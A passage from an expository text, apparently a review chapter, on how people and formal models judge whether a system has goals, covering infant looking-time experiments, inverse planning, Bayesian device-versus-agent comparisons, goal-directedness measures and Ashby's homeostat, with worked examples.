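| He stayed silent while it beeped | −0.20; −0.40 in a repeat | 3 of 16 |
| He talked to it, but it stayed silent | – | 6 of 20 |
| A foam object with blinking lights took his place, and it replied | – | 2 of 17 |

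Infants followed the object's turns after a conversation or a clapping game, but not after exchanges with sticks, although the object had responded just as reliably. The adults showed the same pattern. One explained the object's behavior in psychological terms: "Maybe it turned because it wanted to talk to the lights." Adults who saw the experimenter talk to an unresponsive object used such terms less often than those who saw it reply, so friendly treatment was not enough on its own either.

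Infants may have learned that turning heads point toward interesting events. This could explain why they looked toward the indicated side, but it can't easily explain why the sticks made a difference, since both lamps came on after every turn in all the infant conditions. A second group of infants also showed the conversation result. The hand-clapping result is less certain because the hand-clapping group's looks did not differ from chance when scored in two other common ways.

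The experiments also leave it unclear what the exchange with sticks lacked. Knocking sticks together was not a familiar game, and the experimenter didn't smile while he did it. Beier and Carey suggest two possibilities. Infants may recognise particular routines, such as conversation, in which an agent usually takes the other part. Or they may look for general signs that two parties are engaging each other, in which case adding a smile and an emotional reaction to the exchange with sticks might be enough for infants to attribute agency.

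Watching an exchange may also differ from taking part in one. In other experiments that Beier and Carey describe, 12-month-olds followed the attention of an animated object that had moved in response to their own leg kicks, and 8-month-olds did so after an object responded to their gaze. These exchanges had few of the social features of a conversation. An infant in such an exchange still needs some way to rule out a mirror, which reflects every movement perfectly. The psychologist John Watson proposed that infants from about four months prefer responses that are frequent but imperfect, which would favour people over mirrors.

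### One end by different routes

If a shape moves from left to right and stops beside a disc, an observer can't tell whether it was heading for the disc or only moving to the right. A second journey from another starting point or by another path can resolve this. When the routes vary but the endpoint stays the same, the endpoint is the better candidate for a goal. Psychologists call such behaviour equifinal, and it is close to what McShea calls plasticity.

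In Amanda Woodward's 1998 reaching experiment, infants repeatedly saw a hand reach for one of two toys. She then swapped the toys' positions, and the hand either took the old path to the other toy or a new path to the same toy. Infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy, as though the change of object mattered more to them than the change of path. They didn't show the same pattern when a rod replaced the hand.

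The difference between hand and rod suggested that young infants might attribute goals only to people. In 2005, Kyoko Kamewari and colleagues reported that infants of six and a half months attributed goals to a human and a humanoid robot that went around an obstacle, but not to a moving box. Csibra replied in 2008 with an experiment in which the box varied its approach slightly each time, and infants of the same age treated it as having a goal. The infants in the earlier study may therefore have failed to attribute a goal to the box because its path never varied, not because of its shape.

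The end state of an action also has to stand out to be seen as a goal. In a 2007 study, Szilvia Biro and Alan Leslie considered a noticeable effect at the end of an action as a cue, along with self-propulsion and variation in the approach. Beier and Carey count this study among the evidence that such an effect leads infants to see a goal when the end state would otherwise be hard to pick out.

The ball in a bowl also reaches the same place by varied routes, but probably nobody in ordinary life thinks it has a goal, because people can see the bowl and its slope fully explains the ball's movement. On a blank screen, they see no slope, so a dot that kept returning to one place might well seem to want to be there.

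### The barrier and the jump

A dog that wants a bone on the far side of a fence will go round the fence, but if someone removes the fence, the dog will run straight to the bone. An observer who expects this is using the efficiency principle, the assumption that an agent pursues its goal in the most efficient way the circumstances allow. The principle connects an action, a goal and a set of constraints, and an observer who knows two of these can often work out the third. Computer models that infer a person's goals by inverse planning, or working backwards from efficient plans, rely on the same assumption.

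In 1995, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues tested whether infants use the intentional stance, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. Twelve-month-olds watched an animation in which a small circle and a large one stood on opposite sides of a barrier and pulsed in turn. The small circle approached, stopped at the barrier and went back, then approached again, jumped over the barrier and touched the large circle. The experimenters repeated the animation until the infants habituated, meaning they looked much less than at first.

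Then the barrier disappeared. In one test, the small circle made the same jump through the empty space, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The jump had been the shortest route available with the barrier in place, but now it was longer than necessary. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen that movement many times and had never seen the straight approach.

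Researchers call this a violation of expectation. They take longer looking to mean that an event conflicts with what the infant expected, in this case that the circle would use the shorter route. Gergely and colleagues thought that earlier evidence for intention-reading in infants had simpler explanations. Infants can tell people from objects, and they point and reach to get things, without interpreting anyone as a rational agent. The researchers believed that to attribute an intention, an infant must be able to expect the most rational action in a new situation, such as the one created by the missing barrier.

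Two simpler explanations for the looking times don't fit the results. If infants had just looked longer at whatever was new, they would have looked longer at the straight path. If they had just liked watching jumps, a second group of infants should also have looked longer at the jump in the test. This group had seen the small circle make the same jumps while the barrier stood off to one side, where it blocked nothing, and they looked about equally long at both movements. The first group's preference therefore depended on where the barrier had been, though this doesn't show that they looked longer because the jump was now unnecessary.

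Infants still responded to the change in efficiency when Csibra, Gergely and their co-workers removed signs of animacy, such as pulsing and self-started movement, in experiments published in 1999. This makes it less likely that infants responded because those signs led them to treat the circles as animals and apply what they knew about animals. In a 2003 study, the researchers hid part of the scene. Twelve-month-olds saw a shape jump over an area behind a screen, and they looked longer when the screen was removed and there was nothing to jump over. The infants seem to have inferred an obstacle from the jump, which a preference for a particular movement would not easily explain.

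Learning from experience is harder to rule out. By twelve months, infants have seen many people walk straight to things when nothing is in the way. They could find the unnecessary jump odd because it is rare, without understanding why people walk straight. In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues tested prediction more directly by recording where infants looked before a character moved. The character had always taken a long path because something blocked the short one. When the short path opened, the infants still looked first at the long path. Infants may therefore notice inefficiency without using efficiency to predict what will happen, although Gergely and colleagues had asked for prediction.

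Doubts about looking time go beyond this experiment. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, describe a long-running dispute in which critics attribute longer looking to perceptual preferences. An infant might look longer because it is surprised, interested or working to process a complicated picture. They compared looking time with social looking, in which an infant turns to another person. Six-month-olds showed more social looking after somebody had secretly exchanged one object for another. Such a measure could help show whether infants find the unnecessary jump puzzling or just enjoy watching it.

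Even if infants do expect efficiency, they may not be attributing mental states. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) contrasts two answers to why the chicken crossed the road, "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side". The first mentions only the road and its far side, while the second adds a desire. The paper proposes that infants begin with the first kind of explanation and later build the second on top of it. An infant could then expect the circle to go straight because the way is clear, without supposing that the circle believes the way is clear. In Dennett's terms, this infant predicts rational action from the real situation without first working out beliefs. An observer who does attribute beliefs would make different predictions only if the circle were mistaken about the barrier.

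The efficiency principle can give observers evidence of a choice of means, which Powers's test doesn't. Unlike the thermostat with the smothered radiator, the circle jumps only when it can't go straight, and observers who see it do both have this evidence. The evidence is slight, however, because an animator could produce both movements with a rule as simple as a thermostat's.

### A ladder of perceived agency

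In a chapter called *A ladder of agency in perceived animacy*, Gao and his colleague Ning Tang rank these impressions from rapid motion at the bottom to intentional commitment at the top. Someone is committed in this sense if they choose one goal among several and stick to it even when another becomes more attractive.

The evidence for the bottom of the ladder is good, at least for adults' impressions that a shape is alive. Parovel's *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* reviews many displays in which particular patterns of motion produce these impressions automatically. Of the cues between the bottom and the top, pursuit has the best support, because experimenters can measure how people search and steer as well as what they report. Several infant experiments support efficient action as a cue, but researchers still disagree about what the looking times mean.

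For the richest kind of agent, one that commits to a goal, the clearest evidence concerns how people act. In a 2023 study, Gao, Tang and others had participants steer through a grid toward either of two equally good destinations. When an unexpected drift carried them closer to the other destination, people tended to keep going to the one they had first chosen, while a program that maximised its expected reward switched. This shows that commitment visibly affects a path. A separate study would need to test whether viewers reliably recognise this effect in a moving dot, ideally by comparing it with a dot that switches whenever switching would shorten its path.

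Observers can also reach a higher rung of the ladder without going through the lower ones, since infants attributed goals to shapes that gave no sign of moving by themselves.

### Robots and chatbots

Robots share some of these cues with the shapes, since they move, turn toward people and go around obstacles, but a chatbot doesn't move. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews why people nevertheless describe chatbots as having minds, and names language, which the shapes lacked, as the main trigger. People ordinarily meet fluent, relevant language only from other people, so it suggests a speaker with beliefs and intentions, and this impression may persist even when they know the speaker is a program. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, already credited it with understanding. The review compares this tendency with what Heider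 and Simmel found, but people may see minds in both cases without responding to the same cues. The closest match is turn-taking, because a chatbot replies to its user much as the furry object replied to the experimenter. But a chatbot's replies also have content, so turn-taking alone can't be credited with their effect. For robots, the observer's background also matters. In research described in the review, people judged scenes of humans with robots, and belief in spirits in nature was associated with attributing thought to the robot among East Asian participants, but with attributing emotion among Western ones. Motion and responsiveness therefore probably contribute to how people see robots, while the evidence on chatbots points mostly to language.

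## Weighing a goal-based description against a mechanical one

The efficiency principle lets an observer infer a goal from a route. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) turned this inference into a calculation and compared the results with people's judgements. The calculation finds the most probable goal of something the observer already takes to be an agent. To decide whether it is an agent at all, the observer has to compare descriptions that include a goal with descriptions that don't.

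### From a path to a goal

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the observer thought each goal was before seeing any movement. For each candidate goal, the observer multiplies the prior by the probability that an agent with that goal would take the observed path. The observer then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

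The middle term requires a theory of how agents act. In Baker and colleagues' version, every move has a cost until the agent reaches its goal, so a perfectly rational agent would take the shortest route. Their agent is only approximately rational, and chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the cost is that of reaching the goal starting with that move. The number β sets how reliably the agent chooses the lowest-cost move. At zero it moves at random, and at high values it almost always chooses the best move.

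An agent on an open grid can move one square north, south, east or west, with a penalty of 1 per move. (Baker and colleagues also allowed diagonal moves and standing still.) Goal A is three squares east of the agent and goal B is three squares north. The observer considers the two goals equally likely, sets β to 1, and assumes for simplicity that after its next move the agent will take the shortest route to its goal. The agent steps east.

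If its goal is A, a journey that begins with a step east costs 3, and one that begins with any other step costs 5:

P(east | A) = e⁻³/(e⁻³ + 3e⁻⁵) = 0.71

If its goal is B, north is the step that leads to a journey of 3, and east is one of the three that lead to a journey of 5:

P(east | B) = e⁻⁵/(e⁻³ + 3e⁻⁵) = 0.096

The step is 7.4 times as probable under A, so the probability of A rises from 50 to 88 percent. A second step east raises the odds in favor of A to about 88 to 1. But an observer who initially thought B nine times as likely as A would still think B slightly more likely after the first step, at 55 percent. The result also depends on the assumed reliability, β. Starting from 50 percent, the first step raises the probability of A to 98 percent if β is 2, but only to 73 percent if β is 0.5.

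### How closely people's judgements match

Baker and colleagues showed people animated circles moving through simple mazes with up to three marked goals. In the first experiment, 16 participants rated how likely each goal was when the animation paused. In the second, another 16 saw a longer stretch of the path and rated what the circle's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants saw up to four journeys by the same circle and predicted its route from a new starting point.

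The researchers tried three ideas of what a goal could be: a single fixed destination, a destination that might change on the way, and a destination with a possible stop before it. They also tried a rule of thumb that the goal is whatever the circle has just moved towards. Each entry below is the correlation between a model's predictions and the participants' average ratings, on data not used to fit the model.

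| Model | Goal now | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest heading only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model fits very well in every experiment, but which model is best varies, and the rule of thumb fits almost as well in the first two. Most paths head clearly towards one place, so the rule and the full calculation give similar results for them. The results differ for displays where the wall had a gap and the circle went round the wall anyway, because a circle heading for B would have used the gap. Some moves later, when the circle's latest step suited A and B equally, participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. Under the rule of thumb, which doesn't take the earlier detour into account, A and B were about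 equally likely.

The model that best matched people's ratings changed between experiments, which looks like picking a model after the fact. To address this, Baker and colleagues calculated how well each model explained the circles' movements, without using the ratings. In each experiment, the model that best explained the movements also best matched the ratings, so participants may have been choosing the kind of goal that suited what they saw.

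In the third experiment, people became more confident that the circle was making a deliberate stop when the detour was longer, and when the circle passed through the same square from different starting points. The calculation gives the same result. A goal with a stop has a lower prior because it is more complicated, but under a fixed goal, every square of the detour counts as a lapse. The lower prior is necessary because any path fits perfectly if the observer adds enough stops.

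These experiments did not test how people decide whether to treat the circle as an agent. The experimenters told participants that they were watching members of an intelligent alien species, and the same assumption was built into the models. Inverse planning would yield a most probable goal even for a falling leaf, perhaps the patch of grass where it landed. Baker and colleagues recognised this and were working on a model that would also consider inanimate motion.

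### A mixture of devices and a mixture of goal-seekers

Orseau and colleagues made the missing comparison between goal-based and mechanical descriptions in the paper that treated the thermostat as a borderline case. Their observer has a record of what a system sensed and did, and two families of hypotheses about it, one treating the system as a device and the other as an agent. The observer describes a device by stating its policy directly, and an agent by stating a goal and working out which actions would best achieve it.

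The observer can use a mixture over a whole family of devices or goals instead of choosing one in advance. Each hypothesis in the family assigns the record a probability, and the mixture averages these probabilities using the weight each hypothesis had at the start.

M_d = Σ w_d × P(actions | inputs, device d)

M_g = Σ w_u × P(actions | inputs, agent with goal u)

Orseau and colleagues gave the two mixtures an equal prior of one half. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

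P(agent | record) = M_g/(M_d + M_g)

They tested this on a yellow triangle that can move in four directions through a small grid of corridors with four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle responds only to the kind of square in front of it (wall, empty, or one of the four colours) and to its own last move. There are 24 such situations, and over 100 trillion rules that assign one move to each. The device mixture covers these rules and less reliable versions of them. In effect, it learns the rule from the record. The first time a situation arises, it gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move each time the situation recurs, that move gets 2/5 the second time and 1/2 the third. A device description therefore assigns lower probability mainly when a situation is new or the triangle acts inconsistently.

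The agent mixture has four goals, one for each balloon. Its agents know the layout and can find the quickest way to their balloon from anywhere, but they make mistakes. At each step, an agent takes one of its best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, the error rate. The observer doesn't know ε, so the mixture averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose exactly one move is best at each of ten steps. Given the goal, the sequence of ten best moves has a probability of 1/11, and a sequence with one mistake has a probability of 1/330. Choosing directions at random would produce any particular ten-move sequence with a probability of about one in a million, so even the sequence with a mistake is strong evidence for the goal.

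### The triangle's runs

Orseau and colleagues report the results as negative log likelihoods. Each is the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the record, with the minus sign dropped, so a lower number means a better description. The odds below assume the equal prior, under which a difference of d between two descriptions corresponds to odds of e^d to 1 in favor of the one with the lower number.

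| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

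Circling fits the description of a device because the same few situations recur and each gets the same response. None of the four goals explains it. Choosing among the four directions at random would score 34.66 over 25 steps, slightly better than the agent mixture's score.

The clumsy journey gave much stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one. It was longer, and the blue balloon was hard to reach, so the triangle had more chances to go wrong, yet it still reached the balloon. An observer learns very little from the random run, since neither mixture did better than the die, which would score 138.63. The odds of 12 to 1 mean only that the device mixture did slightly less badly, so an observer who looked only at the final probability of 0.92 could overrate the device description. This is a drawback of comparing only two families, because one has to come out ahead even when both fit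 poorly.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned toward the green one before reaching it. The device mixture scored 64.49. An agent mixture whose goals could not change scored worse, at 92.14, so an observer using it would have decided on a device at odds of about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to switch goals, with a probability that shrinks as the run goes on. The agent's score fell to 30.30, which put the odds at about 700 trillion to one for an agent. Baker and colleagues likewise found that people readily suppose a change of goal. The same record can therefore count overwhelmingly for or against agency, depending on what kind of agent the observer considers.

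### What goes on the two lists

The comparison favoured a device when the triangle turned each time it met a wall. Orseau and colleagues think the behaviour no longer looks like agency once the observer has the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right", though they admit that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls. But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. The experiment compared the rule only with wanting a balloon, so it doesn't show whether a goal of avoiding walls would have done better.

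The list of devices is also restricted. The agents know where they are in the grid, whereas the devices see only one square ahead and remember one move. Some of the agents' advantage may come from this extra knowledge rather than from having goals. A fairer comparison might use a device with a separate instruction for every square. This wouldn't help much on a single journey, since each square would be new. But if the triangle repeated the journey, the instructions would predict it better and better, and each repetition would add less evidence for a goal. A journey from a new starting point would add more. This is the same evidence that led people in Baker and colleagues' third experiment to infer a deliberate stop.

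The prior is easier to deal with because its effect is visible. The straight run multiplies the observer's prior odds by about 940. An observer who initially thought that one moving triangle in 10,000 was an agent would end up giving this one only a 9 percent chance of being an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability, which should reflect the observer's background knowledge. For them, whether something is an agent is always relative to an observer. Even if the probability is relative in this way, some lists may still be better than others, for example because they predict new runs more accurately.

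### Letting in every possible description

An obvious remedy for short lists is to include every rule that a computer could follow. Orseau and colleagues consider doing this with a universal prior, due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The observer writes each rule as a program in a fixed programming language and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler rules get more weight. The observer can weight goals in the same way.

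This limits how strongly the evidence can favor an agent, because one of the programs on the device list is an interpreter for agents, which accepts a goal and works out the best actions. If the interpreter takes c bits, any agent whose goal takes ℓ bits to write down also appears on the device list, as a program of about ℓ + c bits that makes exactly the same predictions. The device mixture therefore gives every record at least 2^(−c) times the probability that the agent mixture does, and the odds for an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches. A 20-bit interpreter would cap the odds at about a million to one. A realistic interpreter would probably be much longer, making the cap too high for any observer to reach. But the cap depends on the choice of language, and a language with a built-in planning command would make c very small. The existence of a cap follows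 from the invariance theorem in computer science, by which changing the language changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount.

Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the problem with a speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. Working out the best route to a distant goal can take a lot of computation, so the prior penalises a mechanical description that contains a planner. It does not penalise agent descriptions for the same planning. The comparison then favours agents too much, because if any device can also be described as an agent with a suitable goal, everything may start to look like an agent. They propose to compensate by adding a penalty to agent descriptions, for instance by counting the length of each goal twice. This may work in practice, but the observer sets that penalty by hand, and it affects whether the system is judged to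 be an agent, which the comparison was supposed to determine.

### The rock in the pipe

Suppose a rock rolls down a hillside and lodges in the mouth of a drainpipe, where by chance it fits exactly and stops the water. The rock's behaviour happens to be optimal for the goal of stopping the water, because it could do no better than stay where it is.

Oddly, the formulas for the triangle can favor an agent just because the observer allows the rock more options, even though nothing about the rock has changed. Suppose the observer allows two options at each tick of the clock, staying or moving, and lists only one goal, which is to stop the water. After 100 ticks without movement, the device mixture and the agent mixture both give the record a probability of 1/101. If the observer instead allows five options, staying or moving in any of four directions, the agent mixture still gives 1/101, because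 staying is still the only option that serves the goal. The device mixture gives about 1 in 4.6 million, because it averages over many more possible habits, so the odds become about 45,000 to 1 for an agent.

Better lists would correct this. If the observer puts a tenth of the device mixture's weight on the rule "always stay put", the device description wins by about 10 to 1. The goal is also suspect because the observer thought of it only after seeing where the rock had landed, much as Dennett chose his lectern's beliefs to fit its behavior. Someone who listed the goals beforehand would have had to include many other outcomes a rock might bring about, and could give each only a little weight.

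Even so, some rocks will come to rest exactly where one of the listed goals would require. A perfectly reliable agent that wants to stop the water and a device that always stays put will then produce the same record, so the observer cannot tell them apart just by watching. The observer would have to interfere, for example by widening the pipe to see whether anything responds.

### The same behaviour with a different goal

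So far, the observer has assumed that agents pursue their goals fairly well. Without an assumption like this, almost any goal would be consistent with the agent's behaviour.

Reward is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the goal. The simplest reward that makes any behaviour optimal is zero for every outcome, because every action is then as good as every other. This is only a small problem for the methods above. An agent that is indifferent between four moves should make each of them a quarter of the time, so the zero reward is compatible with every record of behaviour but doesn't help predict any of them.

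A more serious problem arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, with all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the complete policy still has to decide how much of it to explain by the reward and how much by the planner. Take a thermostat set to 20 degrees, whose policy is to heat the room whenever it is colder than that. Each of these pairs produces that policy:

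- a competent planner, with a reward for keeping the room near 20 degrees;
- a perverse planner that always picks the worst action by its own standards, with a reward for keeping the room as far from 20 degrees as possible;
- a planner that follows the thermostat's rule whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero;
- a short-sighted planner that takes whatever pays best immediately, with a reward for doing exactly what the thermostat does.

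They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the policy. More observation doesn't help, since the observer in this argument already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, a principle often called Occam's razor, doesn't rule out the strange pairs if simplicity means the length of the shortest program. Any pair that fits must generate the policy, and running a planner on a reward is a simple operation, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The third and fourth pairs can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The perverse pair is the competent one with two minus signs added, so it's hardly more complicated.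 Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would find reasonable for a human, with its long list of biases, is more complicated than the strange ones. Their argument is partly informal because it assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as one.

Armstrong and Mindermann's practical worry is about machines that learn what people want by watching them. A machine that settled on the wrong pair of planner and reward could serve the opposite of someone's wishes. They conclude that the machine would need assumptions about rewards or planners that observation can't supply. They suggest that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

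The result is less damaging for the narrower question of whether to describe a system by a goal at all, because an observer who can't decide between the competent and the perverse thermostat is still choosing between two goals. But the pair with the zero reward is a mechanical description in other words, since its planner alone determines the behavior. The argument that this pair is nearly as simple as any rival closely resembles the one about the interpreter, so program length alone will not give an observer a decisive reason to prefer the goal.

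Baker and colleagues, like Orseau and colleagues, avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance. Both assume that the agent acts sensibly apart from random lapses. But people's mistakes are often systematic. If someone always walks home the long way out of habit, past the same market, an observer using Baker and colleagues' third model would see good evidence that the market was a deliberate stop. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which repeated mistakes of this kind caused wrong inferences in methods that assume random error.

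### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A more recent method leaves out the list of devices and measures how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They based it on Dennett's claim that attributing goals is justified when it helps with prediction.

The observer first needs to know what a given goal predicts. Assuming a perfect agent would be too strict, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that an agent could have. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that level on average. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, which gives the method its name.) The reason for choosing the most random policy is that it assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. For a single decision,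 these policies have the same form as Baker and colleagues' agent, and choosing a level of success amounts to choosing β. The measure is then

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (ln π_β(action) − ln(1/n)) ]

Here π_β(action) is the probability, under the goal-based prediction, of the action the system took, n is the number of actions it could have taken, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions. E is the average over what the system actually does. The observer picks the β that predicts best.

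Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The mouse's utility (the same sort of number as a reward) is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The value of β that best predicts its behaviour is ln 2, which gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. If each direction were given a probability of 0.5, the average would be ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose a direction at random would score 0.

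A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, arguing that consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently getting it. They mention that one could add a minus sign to the score in such cases. They also prove that doubling or shifting the utilities doesn't change the score, and that a system scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect.

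The highest possible score for a decision is the natural logarithm of the number of options. A thermostat that can only turn the heating on or off can't score more than 0.69 per decision. A Go player choosing among 361 points for the first move could score up to 5.9. The measure gives one way to express why a good game of Go is much stronger evidence of a goal than a thermostat's decisions are.

When the observer doesn't know the goal, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. They tested this in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The agent earned a reward for reaching a goal in the top right corner. As they made more of the agent's moves random, its score fell towards zero, whichever goal they considered. They then made the task easier by enlarging the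 goal from one square to four. The best policy's score with respect to the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would now have succeeded by luck. When they searched for a goal instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent still headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its movements better.

MEG compares a goal-based description only with chance, so it can give a high score to something that Orseau and colleagues would call a device. For a clockwork engine running round a loop of track in their grid, the goal of staying on the track rules out two of the four possible moves at each square, so the engine scores 0.69 per step for that goal. The rock scores even higher, because staying put is the one best policy for stopping the water, and MacDermott and colleagues' theorem gives such a policy the highest score that its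 options allow.

The choice of variables can also make the score meaningless. If the observer allows goals about the system's own actions, every system with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score. This is another form of McGregor and colleagues' trivial attribution. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would give little insight. They recommend looking at effects further out in the world, but a system may have goals about an effect that nobody thought to measure, which would make its score misleadingly low. They treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that a system lacks goals.

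To use this method, the observer needs a record of behaviour and a way to run other policies in the same environment to find out what they would achieve. In large environments, this may take too much computation. The score also depends on where the system spends its time, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if they end up in different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring what a system does after deliberate changes to its environment, as Kenton and colleagues did in an earlier causal test for agents. A goal that predicts behaviour only by coincidence should then stop predicting it.

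## Adaptation and learning as evidence of a richer agent

An observer can interfere with a suspected agent in two ways. With a thermostat, opening a window in January is a disturbance, since the heater still works as before. Rewiring the heater so that it cools is a change of mechanism, because the thermostat's actions now have a different effect. Powers's test uses only disturbances, and a controller with one fixed rule can pass it. To find out whether something learns, an observer has to change what its actions do.

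### A heater that starts to cool

Replace the heater in the room with a heat pump, which can warm or cool it, and keep the gain at 20 and the dial at 20 degrees. With 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 19.05 degrees, as before. Then somebody swaps two wires, so that the pump cools the room when the thermostat calls for heat. The pump's contribution changes sign:

x = a − g(r − x)

At 19.05 degrees, the thermostat signals for 19.05 degrees of warming, but the pump delivers 19.05 degrees of cooling, so the temperature starts to fall. At 18 degrees, the signal is for 40 degrees of warming and the pump delivers 40 degrees of cooling. The error keeps growing until the pump reaches full power. This happens with any gain above 1, because each further degree of shortfall adds more than a degree of cooling. With a gain of 0.5, the room would settle at −20 degrees, much colder than outside.

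A learner would discover that calling for heat makes the room colder and start calling for cooling instead. The two reversals would cancel, and the room would return to 19.05 degrees.

Some changes of mechanism are less revealing. If the pump loses half its power, the gain is in effect 10, and the room settles at 18.18 degrees without any change in the thermostat's rule. An observer who saw only that the room stayed fairly warm might wrongly credit the thermostat with learning. If the machine could only cool, it could not keep a room at 20 degrees on a freezing day, and a thermostat that switched to leaving it off would have adapted without regaining control. An observer who saw only that the room was cold might miss this adaptation. The observer therefore needs to check both the temperature and whether the rule has changed to suit the new situation.

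### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed a machine that could recover from this kind of reversal. The homeostat had four identical units, each with a needle attached to a pivoted magnet. Currents from the other units turned the magnet, and the needle's position determined the current the unit sent to them. While the needles stayed near the middle, the machine behaved like an ordinary set of linked controllers.

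If a needle swung too far, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 positions. Each position gave the incoming currents a different combination of strengths and directions, which Ashby had chosen at random. The switch kept moving until the needles settled. With four such switches, the machine had 390,625 possible combinations. If Ashby reversed a connection by hand, so that a current that used to bring a needle back now pushed it away, the switches would move to new settings until the needles settled again.

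A thermostat could do the same with a switch that reverses its signals whenever the room has been more than 3 degrees from the dial setting for an hour. If somebody swapped the wires, the room would cool below 17 degrees, the switch would flip and the room would recover. But the switch would respond the same way to a door left open on a cold night, so it would sometimes flip when it shouldn't, move the room further from the setting and have to flip back.

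The homeostat shows how little machinery adaptation needs. It has one feedback loop that moves the needles and a slower one that changes the first loop's rule when the needles move out of range. It searches blindly and keeps no record of settings that worked before, so if Ashby undid the reversal, it might have to search again. It is a richer agent in the minimal sense that it goes beyond feedback around a fixed value, but its recovery gives an observer no reason to credit it with planning.

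### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock that happens to fit the drainpipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

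The definition concerns what the system would do, which may not be clear from a record of its past behaviour. Kenton and colleagues see this as an advantage over Orseau and colleagues' comparison of descriptions, which considers only what the system did and can therefore mistake a lucky rock for an agent. They also point out that when a system makes a single either-or choice, its policy is already so short that describing it by a goal can't shorten the description. Even such a simple policy may change when the consequences change.

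A system can only adapt to a change that it can find out about. An observer can tell a person that the hot and cold taps have swapped places, but an animal or a program may need repeated experience of the new arrangement. If the observer gives the system no chance to discover the change, its failure to adapt is not evidence against agency.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

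If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left succeeds with probability 0.30. The better choice depends on both numbers:

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
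|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A mouse that knows the cheese is now usually on the left will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays put but the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way. In the last row, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and a mouse that wants cheese will still go right. An observer can therefore expect the mouse to respond only when a change is large enough to alter its best choice.

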